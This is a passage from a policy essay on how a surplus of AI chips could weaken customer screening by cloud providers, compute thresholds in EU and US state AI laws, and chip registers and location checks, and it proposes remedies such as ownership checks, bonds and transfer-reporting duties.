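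Another experiment tested how well firms check identities. For *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for other people. In almost half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens did better than those in rich countries, although tax havens compete hard for this business. Pressure from regulators may therefore matter more than competition does. The results also suggest that a customer who wants to hide behind a shell company can usually find someone to set one up.

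The best-known case in compute is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese games business in 2023. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia technology and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had gone missing. An investigation isn't proof of wrongdoing, but the case shows why counting chips isn't enough, since people in another country can use chips that are exactly where they should be.

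Some companies turn down profitable customers. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, and an executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. But Anthropic had plenty of other customers, so its decision is weak evidence of what a struggling neocloud would do.

### Whether a glut would make much difference

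Scarcity hasn't prevented violations. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. The alleged offences took place in 2023 and 2024, when renting an H100 cost much more than in 2025. A shortage gives honest providers plenty of other customers, but it also raises what a banned customer will pay. A glut would therefore worsen screening that was already imperfect.

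A glut could also leave fewer providers to supervise. If most neoclouds fail or sell themselves to larger companies, as Gartner expects, a customer refused by one provider will have fewer others to try. Large providers have more to lose and officials can reach them easily, as Oracle's reported withdrawal from its deal with Tencent suggests. But many neoclouds could go through months of financial trouble before that consolidation, when they would be most tempted to relax their screening. If lenders sold failed clusters in pieces, the number of providers might rise.

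Lenders could demand that providers screen customers more carefully. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the export rule may affect anyone who finances a data centre abroad, because payments from a customer the provider can't legally serve could stop suddenly. Lenders already set conditions on some loans for chips meant for Chinese customers, and neoclouds need lenders' money most when credit is short.

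But lenders mainly care whether customers will keep paying. A customer with dangerous plans would satisfy them if it was legal to serve and had ample money. If the provider defaults, the lenders may take control of the data centre and be just as eager as the provider was to fill it.

### Comparing the remedies

These remedies differ in whom they cover and in how well they would work when providers have spare chips:

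| Remedy | Main cost | Customers covered | Effect of spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and ownership checks on every large order | A fee and a delay for each large customer | Large customers of any nationality, in countries that adopt the rule | Customers may move to countries without it |
| The November 2026 rule | Licences, and checks on customers' customers | Listed-country companies above the threshold, outside the United States | Losing access to new chips matters less |
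| Identity checks on all foreign customers, as proposed in 2024 | Checks on many small accounts | Foreign customers of American cloud companies | Customers may move to providers in other countries |
| Checks as a condition of loans | Small, since lenders already study large contracts | Customers of providers that need to borrow | Strong before a loan, weaker after a default |
| Approval of every subtenant | Slower resale and less privacy for tenants | People renting through resellers | More useful, because more tenants sublet |
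| A shared list of refused customers | Disputes and wrongful refusals | Customers who apply again under the same name or owner | More useful, because there are more providers to try |

Checking every large order seems the best option, because it would cover dangerous customers whom the November rule misses without burdening people who rent a few chips. If every provider had to do the checks, a customer couldn't avoid the delay by going to a competitor. Egan and Heim were right to want international agreement, because otherwise customers could go to a provider abroad. The checks would also need to cover subtenants, or customers could easily avoid them by renting through resellers.

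Governments could shorten the delay by letting customers get approval before they look for chips. A company that expected to need a cluster in March could prove who its owners are in January, and any provider could then accept the company as a customer within a day or two. The approval would have to lapse if the company changed hands.

None of this would deter a provider that is about to fail and can't pay a fine. A government could require large providers to buy a bond, under which an insurer pays the fine if the provider can't. The insurer would then have a reason to inspect how the provider screens customers, and would probably charge a neocloud more if its screening was careless. It would also charge more if the neocloud had heavy debts, so the bond would cost most for companies already struggling to pay their lenders.

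## Testing whether compute thresholds and monitoring would still work

A provider can screen only its own customers, so it can't screen a developer that buys a second-hand cluster. It also can't see whether a customer is training on other chips elsewhere. Governments also regulate developers directly, and several laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties.

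### What a glut would change

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few companies supply it. A glut would leave compute just as easy to measure but would affect the other three properties to different degrees.

Surplus compute would most weaken excludability, the ability to keep people from using chips. Owners could still block anyone's access to a chip by cutting its network connection, but owners with idle chips have less reason to refuse customers.

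The supply of new chips would stay concentrated. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produces, and Nvidia dominates their design. A fall in orders wouldn't create competitors to these companies. But buyers of second-hand chips don't have to deal with any of them, so widespread resales would create many new suppliers.

Officials' ability to detect a training run depends more on its size than on the price of chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and about 37 megawatts at Grok 4's energy use per chip. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 chips and less than 4 megawatts, which would be easy to miss among ordinary data centres. Sastry and colleagues warn that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. In a chip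 glut, more organisations could afford such clusters, so officials would have more sites to check.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues expect compute to become harder to detect and to withhold as the cost of any given capability falls. But as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, few developers will be able to afford the largest runs, and governments can still regulate those developers through their compute.

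### The thresholds and their duties

The EU and three American states have adopted thresholds:

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
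| California SB 53, large developers | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers must also disclose their owners and pay for yearly audits | January 2027 for disclosure |

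Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' threshold definitions materially identical. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, including developers based elsewhere.

The EU and the states count compute differently. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard and that estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer that used cheap chips to generate a lot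 of training text could therefore cross the EU's threshold with a smaller pretraining run.

Neither approach does much about cheap changes to existing models. California defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A company that downloads a published model and retrains it for a few thousand dollars probably falls outside the law, even if the original training run was above the threshold. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

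### What it costs to cross a threshold

At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. The table gives the cost of the final run:

| Price per H100-hour | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 10²⁶ FLOP (American states) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| $0.50 | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| $1.70 | $12 million | $119 million |
| $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| $4.50 | $32 million | $316 million |
| $8.00 | $56 million | $562 million |

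A whole development programme would cost roughly four to ten times as much as its final training run. Even so, at $0.50 an hour, a well-funded start-up could afford a programme that ended in a run above the EU's threshold.

On Epoch AI's list from mid-2025, two developers had an estimated training run above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and eight had at least matched GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵. If rents fell from $2.35 to $0.50, the same money would buy 4.7 times as much compute, so a budget for a GPT-4-sized run would pay for almost 10²⁶ FLOP. As a rough estimate, the number of developers at or near the threshold would then rise from two to about eight.

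Twelve developers on the list had already used at least half of GPT-4's compute, an amount slightly above the EU's threshold. The same fall in rents would bring developers with budgets like those for DeepSeek-V3 and the Emirati model Falcon-180B, which each took less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the threshold too. These counts leave out organisations that would start training large models only because chips had become cheap, but some developers would keep the savings instead of training larger models.

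Regulators' workload is growing even without a glut. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from roughly 30 by 2027 to more than 200 by 2030. If cheap chips quadrupled the number, as in the calculation above, there would be about 120 in 2027, a level the projection otherwise reaches around 2029. If four specialists need six weeks to review a model, 30 models a year would require about 15 full-time specialists, and 120 would require about 60.

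The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, enacted from SB 315, requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law. Smaller frontier developers don't pay, although officials also have to review their incident reports. If a compute glut mainly added small developers, the large ones would pay for most of the extra supervision.

### How thresholds can fail

Cheap chips could put more developers above a compute threshold than officials can supervise. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, assumes that regulators can focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies because nobody else can afford a frontier run. He proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, which he argues would work partly because these chips are scarce. In a glut, companies would have less reason to accept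 oversight because they could buy the chips elsewhere.

*Certified Safe (2024)* also expects few models to need regulation, because training them is so expensive. It proposes that developers get a regulator's permission before starting a training run above a large compute threshold, then agree with the regulator on tests the model must pass before release. The regulator might manage five such applications a year, but with fifty it would have to hire many more experts, delay training runs or check each application less carefully.

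Dangerous models can also fall below a threshold as algorithms improve, whatever chips cost. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in 15 to 25 months. Cheap chips contribute to this only indirectly, by letting researchers run more of the experiments that improve algorithms. Specialised models may need far less compute from the start. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which was trained with fewer than 10²³ FLOP and predicted protein structures better than any person could. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless models.

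Cheap chips could also move training to places where officials don't see it. A developer could split a run among several cloud providers, which Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". Its legal duties would stay the same, because the thresholds apply to the total, but the authorities might not know that the run took place. Providers might detect the split if they shared and compared records of how much data their clusters exchange and with which addresses. The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 synchronised just once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could synchronise even less often to disguise the pattern.

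A developer that buys chips from a failed operator has no cloud provider to report it. A fully peer-to-peer training run might also have no company to regulate and no one able to stop it. No project had achieved such a run when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025, and public runs over the internet are still far smaller than those of the leading developers. For now, a private buyer with a few thousand second-hand chips in one building seems a more likely way for a large run to escape notice.

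### Moving the threshold

A regulator with too many developers to supervise could raise the threshold. If GPU rents fell from $2 to $0.50 an hour, raising the EU's threshold to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would keep the cost of reaching it at $14 million. But a model just below the new threshold would be as dangerous as before. To keep covering the same capability as algorithms improve, the EU would instead have to lower its current threshold to between 1.7 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a year, which would bring in many more developers.

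Regulators could avoid choosing a fixed number by covering every model that used, say, at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. This would limit the workload, but a developer might not know how much compute its competitors had used until after it trained its own model. California's Department of Technology must consider this kind of uncertainty, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered, in its yearly review of the state law's definitions, which starts by January 2027. The department can only recommend that the legislature change them. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law, and can also apply the stricter duties to a particular model below it.

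### Using revenue or spending

The American states limit the workload by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, a threshold that doesn't depend on the price of chips. Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a large company can't avoid the duties by training its models in a small subsidiary.

But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise $35 million, train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at $0.50 per GPU-hour and have no revenue. It would still have to publish a report and disclose safety incidents, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit. Revenue is also measured over the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could go many months without the extra duties. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks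 in future and require further legislation.

New York's AI safety law originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than $100 million once GPU rents fall below about $1.42 an hour. A compute glut could therefore have exempted models without making them any less capable. The state later replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

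A test based on a company's total research spending would cover a well-funded start-up even before it had any customers. The test would cover fewer developers as chips got cheaper, but its coverage would shrink more slowly than that of a test based on compute spending, because research spending includes salaries, which wouldn't fall with the price of renting chips.

### Testing what models can do

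Regulators care about compute mainly because it helps them guess what a model can do, so they could instead test models directly for dangerous abilities. A test would identify a capable model even if it had used little compute. But Belfield points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even release, when someone could already have stolen it.

Capabilities can also appear suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early versions of GPT-3, which scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But the jumps still matter for tasks where only a correct answer is useful.

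*Certified Safe* proposes estimating a model's capabilities at intervals during training, as well as testing the finished model. It concedes that researchers still need to develop reliable tests for many of the requirements. Testing every model would be expensive, so the authorities could use a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then use the results to decide which need stricter rules. This wouldn't help with a model they didn't know about.

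Tests would also add to the workload in a compute glut. Governments could require developers to pay independent testers, much as Illinois requires large developers to pay for audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of SB 315, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer or being paid according to the result. It schedules the first audits for 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

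### Registers and location checks

A register of chips would help officials find training runs that developers don't report. Sastry and colleagues explore an international register as one of several policies, though they don't all agree that it is desirable. Belfield outlines a system with a unique identifier for each advanced chip, a record of every change of owner, and random audits.

The audits wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose an owner claims to have 20,000 chips in a data centre but has secretly sold 5% of them. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number, has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

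A register would be harder to start than to maintain, because manufacturers have already sold millions of AI chips and some have since changed hands. Owners may object to revealing how much compute they have, since competitors or foreign governments could exploit the information if it leaked. The register would also need to record anyone renting a large cluster, not just the chips' owners. Limiting it to data-centre chips would spare people with gaming computers from having to register.

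Belfield also describes a way to monitor how chips are used without reading customers' data. An auditor sends a cryptographic problem to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be running an unreported training run. The auditor would still need records of legitimate jobs, because the chip may instead be running a paying customer's job.

Hardware could also help confirm where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the server receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip can't be more than 1,500 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. If the server is in Johor, that would rule out mainland China. An owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the check works unless someone has copied the key or tampered with the chip.

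Location checks would help against smuggling, but they wouldn't show whether a laboratory in another country was using the chip remotely. Existing chips might need new software, which their owners would have to install. Governments would also have to decide what to do when a chip stops responding, since it could be broken, unplugged or being shipped to a legitimate buyer.

### Making duties survive a sale

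Illinois comes closest to addressing changes of ownership. Its large developers must renew their disclosure statements each year and whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it. But the rule doesn't cover transfers of clusters. If a bankrupt neocloud sold 30,000 chips, the rule wouldn't require the buyer to say what it planned to do with them. The penalty for not filing is also small, at $1,000 a day. Over a year, that adds up to about 1% of the cost of a $35 million training run.

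A law could require the seller of a large cluster to report the buyer, and require the buyer to register the chips and take over any monitoring duties. The sale of Global Crossing shows that a government can attach detailed conditions to the purchase of a bankrupt company. The duties should be in law, not only in the seller's contracts, because American bankruptcy courts can often approve the sale of assets free of earlier claims.

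Creditors would probably object that such duties lower the price and delay the sale. Delay is especially expensive when chips are losing value, so officials would need to process routine transfers within days. The law would also have to treat related purchases as one, or a buyer could avoid it by buying a cluster in small lots through several companies.

Registers, transfer duties and any software for location checks would need to be in place before a wave of sales, because officials may not be able to trace chips that have been resold several times. Governments can still change thresholds and improve capability tests afterwards, but they might miss dangerous models in the meantime.

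Governments may not have much time, because CoreWeave has almost $11 billion of debt due in 2027, before Illinois's planned audits begin. Lenders presumably already have inventories of the chips that secure their loans. Governments could start by requiring them to give those inventories to a regulator now and to report any transfer of chips after a default. This would cover many of the chips most likely to be sold, and governments would not have to wait for a worldwide register.
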